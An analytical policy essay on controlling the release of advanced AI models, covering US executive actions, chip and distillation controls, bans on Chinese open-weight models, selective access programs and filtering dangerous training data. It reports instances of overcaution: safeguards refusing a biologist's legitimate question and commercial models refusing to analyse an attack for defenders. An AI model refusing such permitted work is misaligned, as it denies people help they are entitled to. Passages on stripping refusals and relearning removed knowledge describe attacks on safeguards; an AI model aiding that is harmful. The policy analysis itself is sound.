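The AI Diffusion Rule had little time to have any effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation, and decided not to enforce it. The form and date of the promised replacement were unclear, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Without such general rules, the Commerce Department may have little choice but to send private letters to individual companies, as Just Security points out.

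### Testing before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told officials to design a voluntary system in which developers would let the government examine their most capable models before release. A group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) would design the system, and the government could have access for up to 30 days (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026).

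An article in Just Security gives the legal reason for the clause. The president could not require licences without a law authorising him to do so, and the order did not rely on one, so the courts would soon have blocked a licensing requirement. A voluntary system avoids this problem because a company that agrees to a request has little basis to sue.

Adam Conner, who called the result a licensing system in Lawfare, makes his full case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). His best evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI was about to release the model to everyone. At the government's request, it instead released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". The administration approved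 a wider launch on July 8. OpenAI had agreed to all of this, but it had just seen two of a competitor's models become unavailable.

Later reporting favours Conner. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without saying so publicly. This weakens the possible objections that a request isn't binding and that two companies in one summer are too few to show a system.

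Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a release, but he objects that this one decides in secret and without a law from Congress. He imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule them. In his Lawfare article, he also says he could not tell whether the unpublished rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If they do, bodies such as Britain's AISI might lose the chance to test American models early. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued for information about the rules, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

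President Trump's AI framework covers only companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models and expressly does not restrict open ones after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two of the leading Chinese models. A former adviser to President Biden thought it might help Chinese companies, because their American competitors now have an extra step before release.

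Several people want to close this gap by testing open and closed models alike. In his July reply on open weights, Dario Amodei proposed compulsory tests for every sufficiently capable model, wherever it comes from. The tests would cover hacking risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model does what people intend). Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests enforcing such tests on foreign companies by letting a model into the American market only if it passes.

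Testing all models to the same standard is fairer than banning them by nationality, and it targets the dangerous ones. But an open-weight model needs to pass the test before it is published, and the United States cannot make Moonshot delay Kimi's release. If Kimi failed an American test a month after publication, law-abiding businesses would have to stop using it, but attackers would keep their copies. The threat of exclusion might still help, because a Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have a reason to remove dangerous material from its training data before release. The strength of that incentive depends on how much the developer earns from those customers, which is hard to know for a company that gives its weights away.

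Anthropic concedes that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. Amodei thinks that may be possible for biological weapons because China would also suffer from an attack. In the United States, compulsory testing of open-weight models would face the constitutional objections that Thorlin and others have raised.

### Bans on Chinese open-weight models

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, some officials in Washington wanted to go further and keep Chinese models out of the country. The idea was not new. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from 2025:

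- The Commerce Department could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Axios expected this to cut off American access without a licence. Formally, though, the list limits what people may send to a company, and someone who downloads free weights sends it nothing. Its main effect would probably be to frighten corporate lawyers.
- The president could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No company can honestly guarantee that, so this would come close to a ban.
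- The NSA and the White House's cyber office could publish a warning about Chinese AI companies. A warning forbids nothing, but many businesses would follow it.
- The Commerce Department could use its powers over supply chains, which would let it restrict business use more directly.

Officials who feared holding back innovation blocked all four. By July 2026, some of them had left and Chinese models had become much better. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the president's chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries spent weeks discussing sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. On July 24, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed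 off for the time being and concentrated on promoting American models.

Opponents of a ban pointed out that American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best closed ones, and that there were few strong American open-weight alternatives. David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. A source told Axios that these companies or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open models every three to five months. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban.

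Amodei made the most damaging objection on safety grounds, pointing out that a ban on business use would do nothing to stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In terms of Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff, such a ban is very badly targeted, because it removes much of the legitimate benefit and almost none of the harm.

A ban makes more sense if the danger is to the businesses themselves. CrowdStrike, a security company cited in a Just Security article, found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. A power company that used such code might be easier to attack, and a rule against using the model would protect it. Governments already control what software their own agencies buy for similar reasons. According to the same article, however,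 it is hard to separate sensitive uses from others, because code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

Enforcement would be easiest against large companies, but Tom's Hardware notes that many businesses run these models on private machines, where no inspector would see them. An individual could download the weights from a foreign website or by torrent, as people did with LLaMA in 2023. Anyone outside the United States could keep using these models.

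A ban on hosting might have a little more effect on attackers. Kimi K3 needs so many chips that most people can use it only through a company that runs it for them. If American hosts dropped it, careless criminals would have to find a foreign host or rent the chips and set up the model themselves, and some would not bother. The same obstacle would stop many law-abiding small businesses and volunteer programmers from using the model.

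### Chips and distillation

Governments can instead act before a model exists. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the limits several times. The rules bind American chip companies and many foreign ones that depend on American technology. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

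Amodei supports strict limits on chips, mainly because he fears that an authoritarian government could use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He says this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. He regards slower progress on models that criminals could download as a useful side effect. Chip controls could therefore achieve his main aim while only delaying criminals.

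Besides smuggling chips, making their own and finding more efficient methods, Chinese companies can get around the controls by renting American chips in a third country. The advisory opinions that cast doubt on the order against Anthropic help them, because if remote use is not an export, a Chinese developer can train a model on chips that stay in, say, Malaysia. The bill on remote access that Mayer Brown mentions could deal with both the rentals and the doubt about the order, but it would also give officials far more power over ordinary cloud computing.

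Another article in Just Security accepts that export controls impose real costs and delays, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI, partly because open-weight models let people everywhere build on each other's work. That seems a fair judgement of chip controls. They are also the least selective of these measures, because a developer who cannot buy a chip can use it for neither hacking nor cancer research, and testing the finished model cannot correct this.

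Distillation also weakens chip controls. Amodei thinks it lets Chinese developers get within a few months of American ones, but not overtake them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A developer therefore has to search for patterns across many accounts, and some honest customers will look suspicious.

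American developers forbid such copying in their terms of service and can close the accounts of users who do it. A government can impose penalties that a company cannot. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration defended open weights in July while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's work. This position would let the administration punish particular companies for how they trained a model without restricting open models in general.

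It is hard to define when distillation should be an offence. The July open letter in favour of open weights, which Microsoft and others signed, also defended distillation as a common way to improve and test models. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called this the letter's one surprise. A company that distils its own large model into a cheaper one harms nobody, and even copying from a competitor is hard to condemn on safety grounds if the answers concern French grammar. A law against using thousands of false accounts would be easier to defend because it would target the deception rather than the technique. But it could not undo past copying, or stop developers from distilling an open-weight model, whose owner cannot cut off access by closing accounts.

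### Tools with a single illegal purpose

Dual use causes most of these difficulties, so a government might do better with tools that have no legitimate use. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, is a good test. It contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to create sexual images of children, with up to five years in prison. Earlier law already covered the images, but the new offence applies whether or not the police can show that the tool's owner made any images with it.

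The definition depends on what the tool was made or adapted to do. It excludes a general image model, even one that could be misused, but covers a version retrained on abuse images. This avoids most of the dual-use problem, since hospitals and artists lose nothing and the offence is unlikely to spread to ordinary software.

A ban on child sexual abuse images can hinder work to prevent them. A company that wants to know whether its image model can produce them has to try, and making the images is a crime even in a test. In November 2025 the British government therefore proposed letting approved developers and child protection groups carry out these tests.

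Anyone can still download a general image model and retrain it at home to commit the offence, and British police cannot easily reach a person who does so abroad. The law can punish offenders who are caught, deter some others, and give websites and payment companies a clear reason to refuse business. Those results are worthwhile for a crime that many people commit repeatedly. Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images works similarly.

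A similar offence for biological weapons could cover anyone who retrained a model to help make them or who distributed the retrained model. Narrow offences like this are easy to justify, but they would prevent only a small part of the danger that worries governments most. A sufficiently capable general model might give the same help once someone had removed its refusals, and a five-year prison sentence would not deter an attacker who expects to die.

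### Informal pressure

Governments can sometimes restrict work without using a law. VandeHei reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

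The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet stayed secret for months. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organisations to switch to newer encryption, and three days later the two companies confirmed their findings in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and the companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat. The companies had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

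On December 8 Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used encryption. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption* that the ban applies to everyone, including the security professionals Anthropic has approved for other sensitive work. Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption software. Anthropic expects its filters to affect fewer than 6 in 100,000 sessions with its Opus model. It admits that they may also block some permitted work, such as designing new encryption or researching number theory.

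Nobody has shown that the government's request caused the ban, and Anthropic had good reasons of its own. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputes making such a request. That uncertainty is an objection to governing this way. A company can challenge a written order in court and voters can judge it, but neither is possible when the public cannot establish whether officials asked for anything. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a "secret regulatory regime", although he also considers it smart and proactive.

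Secrecy had an advantage in this case, because announcing the discovery early would have shown every rival where to look for weaknesses before anyone had begun to repair them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the newer encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. The risk of alerting rivals is a good reason to keep a discovery quiet for some months, but a much weaker reason to hide the rules under which officials may ask a company to stop its research.

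The ban restricts what customers may do with Claude. It does not apply to other companies' models, and the joint statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. It also does not prevent Anthropic from testing its own unreleased models, which the company justifies as a way to find weaknesses while defenders can still act. If an open-weight model reaches the same level in mathematics, no one's usage policy will bind its users.

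### European and Chinese rules for open weights

The European Union regulates open models through the AI Act. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and it allows the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the technical documentation requirements, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

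That exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations in training, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

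The European threshold is ten times lower than the American one was, but it has the same flaw. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is above it and that the version of R1 with the same score is below it. To cover a model below the threshold, the Commission would have to notice it and designate it separately.

The Act also applies to foreign developers that make a model available in Europe, which under the Commission's guidelines includes posting the weights for public download. If a developer clearly excludes Europe, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans can become responsible instead. The Commission may order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could be as effective as Lutnick's letter if the model is closed. Recalling an open model can remove the official download page and stop businesses from selling products based on it, but existing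 copies remain. The European approach is therefore most useful before publication, when a developer that wants European customers still has a reason to comply.

China's position matters more, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. Its main rules on generative AI, from 2023, give the government detailed control over services offered to the public in mainland China, largely over the content they may show users. The rules exempt developers who do not offer a public service there, and they have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing their weights to the rest of the world.

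That could change. In July 2026 Uren reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Its motives might be more commercial than about preventing attacks, since a government that believes its companies have caught up may want to stop giving their work to foreign competitors. But free models win Chinese companies users and influence abroad, and Beijing would lose some of that. A restriction imposed for commercial reasons could still keep a dangerous model from foreign criminals, at least until someone leaked it.

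### Why one country's ban leaves the capability available elsewhere

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful case for comparing these measures because it is good at hacking and its weights are published. The table covers a law-abiding American business that wants to use the model and a criminal outside the United States who wants to use it for an attack.

| Measure | Effect on the American business | Effect on the criminal abroad |
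|---|---|---|
| An order like the one against Anthropic | None, because it bound only Anthropic | None |
| A licence for exporting weights, as in the 2025 rule | None | None, because the rule excluded published weights |
| A compulsory American test | Loses the model if it fails | Can still download it |
| An American ban on hosting | Has to run the model itself | Can download it or use a foreign host |
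| A ban on tools for one illegal purpose | None | Little, because the model is a general one |
| Limits on chips and distillation | Might get the model later | Might get it later |
| A Chinese ban on publishing the weights | Loses access to them | Also loses access, unless someone leaks them |

Only the measures in the last two rows do much about the criminal, because they apply to Moonshot before it publishes Kimi. Once Kimi is published, the measures against it that an American government can most easily enforce mainly affect American businesses.

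Adding countries to a ban helps, but a single exception can undo much of the benefit. Suppose a developer in the United States could publish a dangerous capability today, one in China in five months, and one in France in nine months. If only the United States forbids publication, everyone gets the capability in five months. If China joins the ban, everyone gets it in nine months. But if China forbids publication and the United States does not, everyone gets it today, just as they would with no ban.

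A ban in China would delay the spread of the capability by four months if the United States had one too, and otherwise wouldn't delay it. Each government has a reason to wait for the others, especially because its own developers start losing customers the day it acts. An agreement would remove that reason, but it would have to include every country with a developer close to building the capability, and the number of such countries will grow as training gets cheaper.

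Some national restrictions are still useful. The country with the most advanced developers can always delay a capability by the length of its lead, and even five months might be valuable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. A government can also protect its own agencies and power stations from badly made models without anyone else's help. But once a foreign company has published a model, a government cannot keep the model's capabilities from criminals by regulating how its own citizens use it.

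## Giving access to some and not others

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish can let approved people use it on the developer's servers, which is known as selective access, or it can publish a version without the dangerous knowledge. With selective access, someone has to decide whom to trust, and the people they turn away may have a fair complaint. Removing the knowledge treats everyone alike, but it works much better for some dangers than for others.

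### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it gave the model to selected defenders instead of the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven organisations that joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

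On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two criteria for joining: a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic, and the organisation meets Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access.

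This is a sensible way to ration something scarce. A small hospital that uses Windows gains more if Microsoft has the model than if the hospital does, because Microsoft can repair a flaw in Windows for everyone. But the hospital benefits only if somebody writes the repair and the hospital installs it.

In May Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where repairs were much slower.

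| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

People had not checked all of the reported flaws, because some maintainers preferred to receive them straight away. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes the dashboard's count of 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or about 6%.

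Anthropic expected the number to rise, since most maintainers had received their reports only recently, and it thought it had missed some unannounced patches. But it agreed that there were too few people to check and repair flaws. Companies repairing their own code were faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy.

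All these figures come from Anthropic, and nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own. The figures still suggest that slow repairs limited the defenders' head start. In Commey's model, a head start works only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 had some of Mythos Preview's abilities within five months. For volunteer projects, more access to the model would have lengthened the list of flaws without providing anyone to fix them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a later fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. The credits pay for Claude's work, so they will help most where Claude can write and test the patches.

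### From invitations to applications

At first, organisations got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview by invitation or by asking. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying by organisations that wanted it. OpenAI similarly vetted security researchers and gave them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

After the June order against Mythos 5, the US government also helped decide who got access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" once the government had approved. It gives no other criterion. The foreign partners that had joined on June 2 were not in that group, although their software was as important as it had been a few weeks earlier. Project Glasswing had selected partners by how much damage an attack on them could do, whereas this approval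 depended at least partly on nationality.

In October Anthropic replaced invitations with a verification programme that has three levels of access. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and the Glasswing partners moved to the level called Specialized Access. Applicants need a paid account, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A separate programme covers life scientists.

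A developer can give users different levels of access without building two models. Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, are the same model with different safeguards. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes gaps like this to Fable's safeguards. The safeguards therefore have little effect on most scientists, but they hinder the few whose work resembles something dangerous, such as the biologist whose question about clinical samples Claude refused.

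Vetted users give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. They pay about a third of what Mythos Preview cost after the free credits ran out, which makes the model more affordable for small defenders.

### Sorting models into tiers

These programmes are one company's decisions about its own products. Several proposals would instead apply a common rule to every developer. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model more openly only as they show it is safe. They point out that, without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous.

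Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers:

- AI for Learning covers deliberately limited models for students and the general public. Anyone could download the weights and use them anonymously.
- AI for Exploration covers more capable models for researchers and businesses. Users would register and identify themselves, and the controls would get stricter as the models became more capable.
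- Full-Scale Frontier AI covers the most capable models. Only vetted organisations could use them, and nobody could download them.

A regulator would assess each model's capability, autonomy, intended field, purpose and safety record, then place the model in the highest tier that any of these indicated. A weak model that can act for long periods without supervision might therefore end up in the top tier, and so might many ordinary programming assistants.

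The tiers would also need frequent revision. If Moonshot publishes a model that matches one in the top tier, keeping the restricted model in that tier mainly inconveniences people who obey the rules. Toh and Jain accept that tiers cannot eliminate misuse. Their scheme works best for capabilities that nobody has published yet, so good early tests are very important.

A developer can also release the weights of one model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Testing by a few partners may reveal a danger before the public release, which the developer cannot reverse. But any partner that receives the weights could leak them, as someone leaked LLaMA's in 2023. Partners that use the model through a server cannot leak the weights this way because they never receive them.

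### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can limit what a model learns by removing documents about, for instance, biological weapons from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtering the data for some of them. An automatic filter flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, and a small AI model then classified the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

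The filtered models had much less knowledge of dangerous biology and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models whose developers had added defences after training. Filtering therefore protects a published model better than trained refusals do, because the knowledge was never in the model.

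The study tested models that were small by 2025 standards, and a larger one might work out more from the harmless documents that remain. The researchers measured knowledge related to biological threats, not whether anyone could make a weapon. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody gave it. So filtering protects against a model that teaches people things they could not find elsewhere, but much less against one that helps them apply what they already have. Filtering also takes the same knowledge away from people who develop vaccines.

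A filter also makes mistakes, and a large model may learn a lot from a few documents that the filter misses. Modular training, which AE Studio and Anthropic worked on in 2026, avoids some of these problems. The developer trains the model on everything but confines what it learns about a dangerous subject to a separate group of weights. The developer can then delete that group from the version it publishes and keep the complete version for vetted users. In principle, one expensive training run could produce models for both the public and the vaccine researchers.

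Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and treated biology as the dangerous subject. Texts labelled as biology changed only the weights the researchers had set aside for that subject. When some of the labels were wrong, deleting those weights removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering biology out of the training data did. Relearning biology took seven times as many training steps as after a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

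That is encouraging, but biology as a whole is easier to label than the small part that helps someone make a weapon. And a method that works on a small model may fail on a leading one, where knowledge of chemistry, medicine and biology overlaps much more. The developer would still have to guard the complete version against theft.

Neither method does much to limit a model's hacking ability. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, so a developer could not prevent it by removing a particular set of documents. A model that could not program would be useless to most of its customers.

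For biology, these methods could settle part of the dispute over openness. In its July reply on open weights, Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because it would otherwise leave the field to China. A safer American model would give hospitals and universities a good model of their own, so governments could discourage dangerous releases without depriving those users of open weights altogether. An attacker could still download a less safe foreign model.

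### Who may decide whom to trust

The developer usually decides who gets access, and it has its own products to sell. Anthropic offers a security tool, Claude Security, so some of the security companies that apply for its best models are also its competitors. Axios raised the possibility that companies with access would build products that others could not match. A start-up that Anthropic turned away, or never answered, might then lose customers for reasons unrelated to its skill.

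The launch partners illustrate this worry, because they are largely the biggest American technology companies. The best defence of choosing them is that flaws in their software endanger the most people, so any honest attempt to protect the public would start with them. That justifies giving them access first, but not making everyone else wait a long time. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In June about 200 organisations had access, which is at most about one in a thousand of those.

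A broader objection is that restricting access gives companies power over ordinary users. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property. If most work comes to depend on AI, the essay suggests, open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A company that controls access can change its rules or prices, or decide that a customer's work is unacceptable, and a customer who has built a business on the model has to accept this. The essay also recognises that open weights make it impossible to keep criminals from using the model.

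Competition offers some protection against an unreasonable developer. That protection is weak when only two or three companies have the capability, and weaker if they all follow the same government's wishes.

Giving the decision to a government would remove the commercial conflict of interest, and voters can replace a government. But governments put their own citizens and companies first, as the June approvals showed. Toh and Jain would prefer an independent body that publishes its criteria and the evidence it requires. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent organisation might be the ideal home for large security projects like Glasswing in the medium term. Such a body would have no product to sell and no foreign policy, though it would need money and rely on developers for much of its information.

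Whoever decides who gets access, some protections would make the result fairer with little loss of security. The decision-maker could publish its criteria, even if it keeps the list of partners private, and could give rejected applicants a reason and a way to appeal. The restriction could also end when a comparable open-weight model appears, since the case for exclusive access depends on attackers not having an equivalent.

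### Countries that rely on someone else's model

The June order showed foreign customers that Washington could take away a model they depended on with a single letter. Many governments now talk about AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without permission from a foreign government or company.

According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that any business could run on its own hardware. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare calls these announcements responses to American policy, but that can be true only of the timing and the advertising, since nobody can train such a model that quickly. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)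 quotes Saif Khan's prediction that much of the world would now lean somewhat more towards Chinese open-weight models.

Poorer countries have fewer choices. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China had 49 of the 101 cloud regions that offer such chips. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power. A country without such equipment cannot train a leading model. It can send its citizens' data to a foreign company, or download the weights of a smaller model and adapt them to its own languages and laws. Restricting open weights would take away the second option, which is the only one that leaves the country in control.

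An AI access scheme divides countries into two classes, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. But the treaty promises countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology and the eventual disarmament of those that have them, whereas countries outside the AI scheme have no such promise.

Open weights do not guarantee independence either. Another article in Lawfare compares them to the cheap telephone equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia then needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The article argues that free weights give suppliers a way into a country's market, because the country also needs chips, software and engineers to use them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, similarly expect the wide adoption of Chinese models to change which countries rely on which.

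China could also stop supplying open-weight models. On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. But *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese Commerce Ministry had recently met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw Beijing moving towards its own system of tiers, in which Chinese companies could release basic models freely, leading models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

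On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the use abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access to them through the developer's servers. Vivek Chilukuri's CNAS note from the same month, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights, and considers what that would mean for countries seeking AI sovereignty.

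If the final rules prevent Chinese companies from publishing their best weights, foreigners could still use the models on Chinese servers, but they would depend on Beijing just as Fable's foreign users depended on Washington in June. The draft rules did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But Cheung and Wang think China supports open weights partly because it is short of computing power and behind the United States, so its support may weaken as it catches up.

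One clear advantage of open weights is that a downloaded model keeps working even if the supplier stops publishing new ones. A country using it would gradually fall behind but have time to find an alternative, whereas a country cut off from a closed model loses it that day.

Some countries could try to build that alternative together. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack", a set of open models and varied hardware that would compete with American and Chinese systems. It would work only if a group of medium-sized powers agreed on common standards and pooled their purchasing. The Centre for Future Generations wants the European Union to direct some of its roughly €2 trillion of annual public purchasing to European open-weight developers. The Centre would combine this with tiered release, because a single serious misuse could discredit open models altogether.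 That is probably right, and it means sovereignty and safety are not always opposed, since a government that publishes its own model has to answer for what other people do with it.

### Whether closing access drives use out of sight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) also makes a practical argument against restriction. It claims that people who lose access to a model and have no supervised alternative turn to smugglers, foreign suppliers and private machines, where nobody can monitor them. If so, a restriction could leave governments knowing less about misuse without reducing it much.

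The paper gives three main pieces of evidence:

- Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people evade export controls, but the controls were on chips. It does not show that anyone changed models.
- By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free software let people run compressed ones at home. This happened while publishing weights was legal almost everywhere, so it is evidence of what happens under openness.
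- In a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff were using public AI tools that the organisation had banned. This is the closest to the claim, because people were ignoring a ban on AI itself. But many public tools run on their developers' servers. The employer lost sight of what its staff were doing, while a developer could still see it.

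None of this evidence compares people's behaviour before and after they lost access to a model. The announcements that followed the June order don't either, since they show what suppliers offered, not how many customers moved. Hugging Face's security team is a better example. It moved from a monitored service to a private one in July, running GLM-5.2 on its own machines after commercial models refused to analyse an attack. But this is a single case, and the users were defenders.

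The claim is still plausible, particularly for honest users in a hurry, but it is limited because, according to the paper, more people would remain where they can be monitored if they had a good supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored service. Project Glasswing is one such alternative. The argument is therefore strongest against refusing people who have no supervised alternative, and much weaker against selective access that is wide and quick enough.

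The paper favors publishing weights widely and putting controls in the chips to check and record how people use them. That would keep many of the benefits of openness. But existing chips have no such controls, and chips that report their owners' activity would raise privacy concerns.

### People who bear the risk

Complaints about unequal access usually come from people who want the model, but its release may also harm people who never use it. Suppose a published model leads to 1,000 extra attacks on hospitals in each of two countries (these figures are invented). Hospitals in the first country stop 95% and those in the second stop 60%, so 50 attacks succeed in the first and 400 in the second. The second country is likely to be the poorer one, with older computers and fewer security staff. Its patients had no say in the release, and the developer was probably foreign.

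Fairness to poorer countries is a reason for both openness and control. These countries need access to capable models more than rich countries do, because they cannot train their own, but they are also more vulnerable to criminals who use such models. A poor country's government might reasonably want open weights for a good general model and strict control of one that can break into hospital computer systems.

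A developer can also let others use a model without publishing it. Anthropic gave its partners free credits and offered Mythos Preview through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It could do the same for a hospital network in Kenya or a power company in Peru. Access to the model and help with patching would protect the hospital network more than a copy of the model that requires dozens of expensive chips to run.

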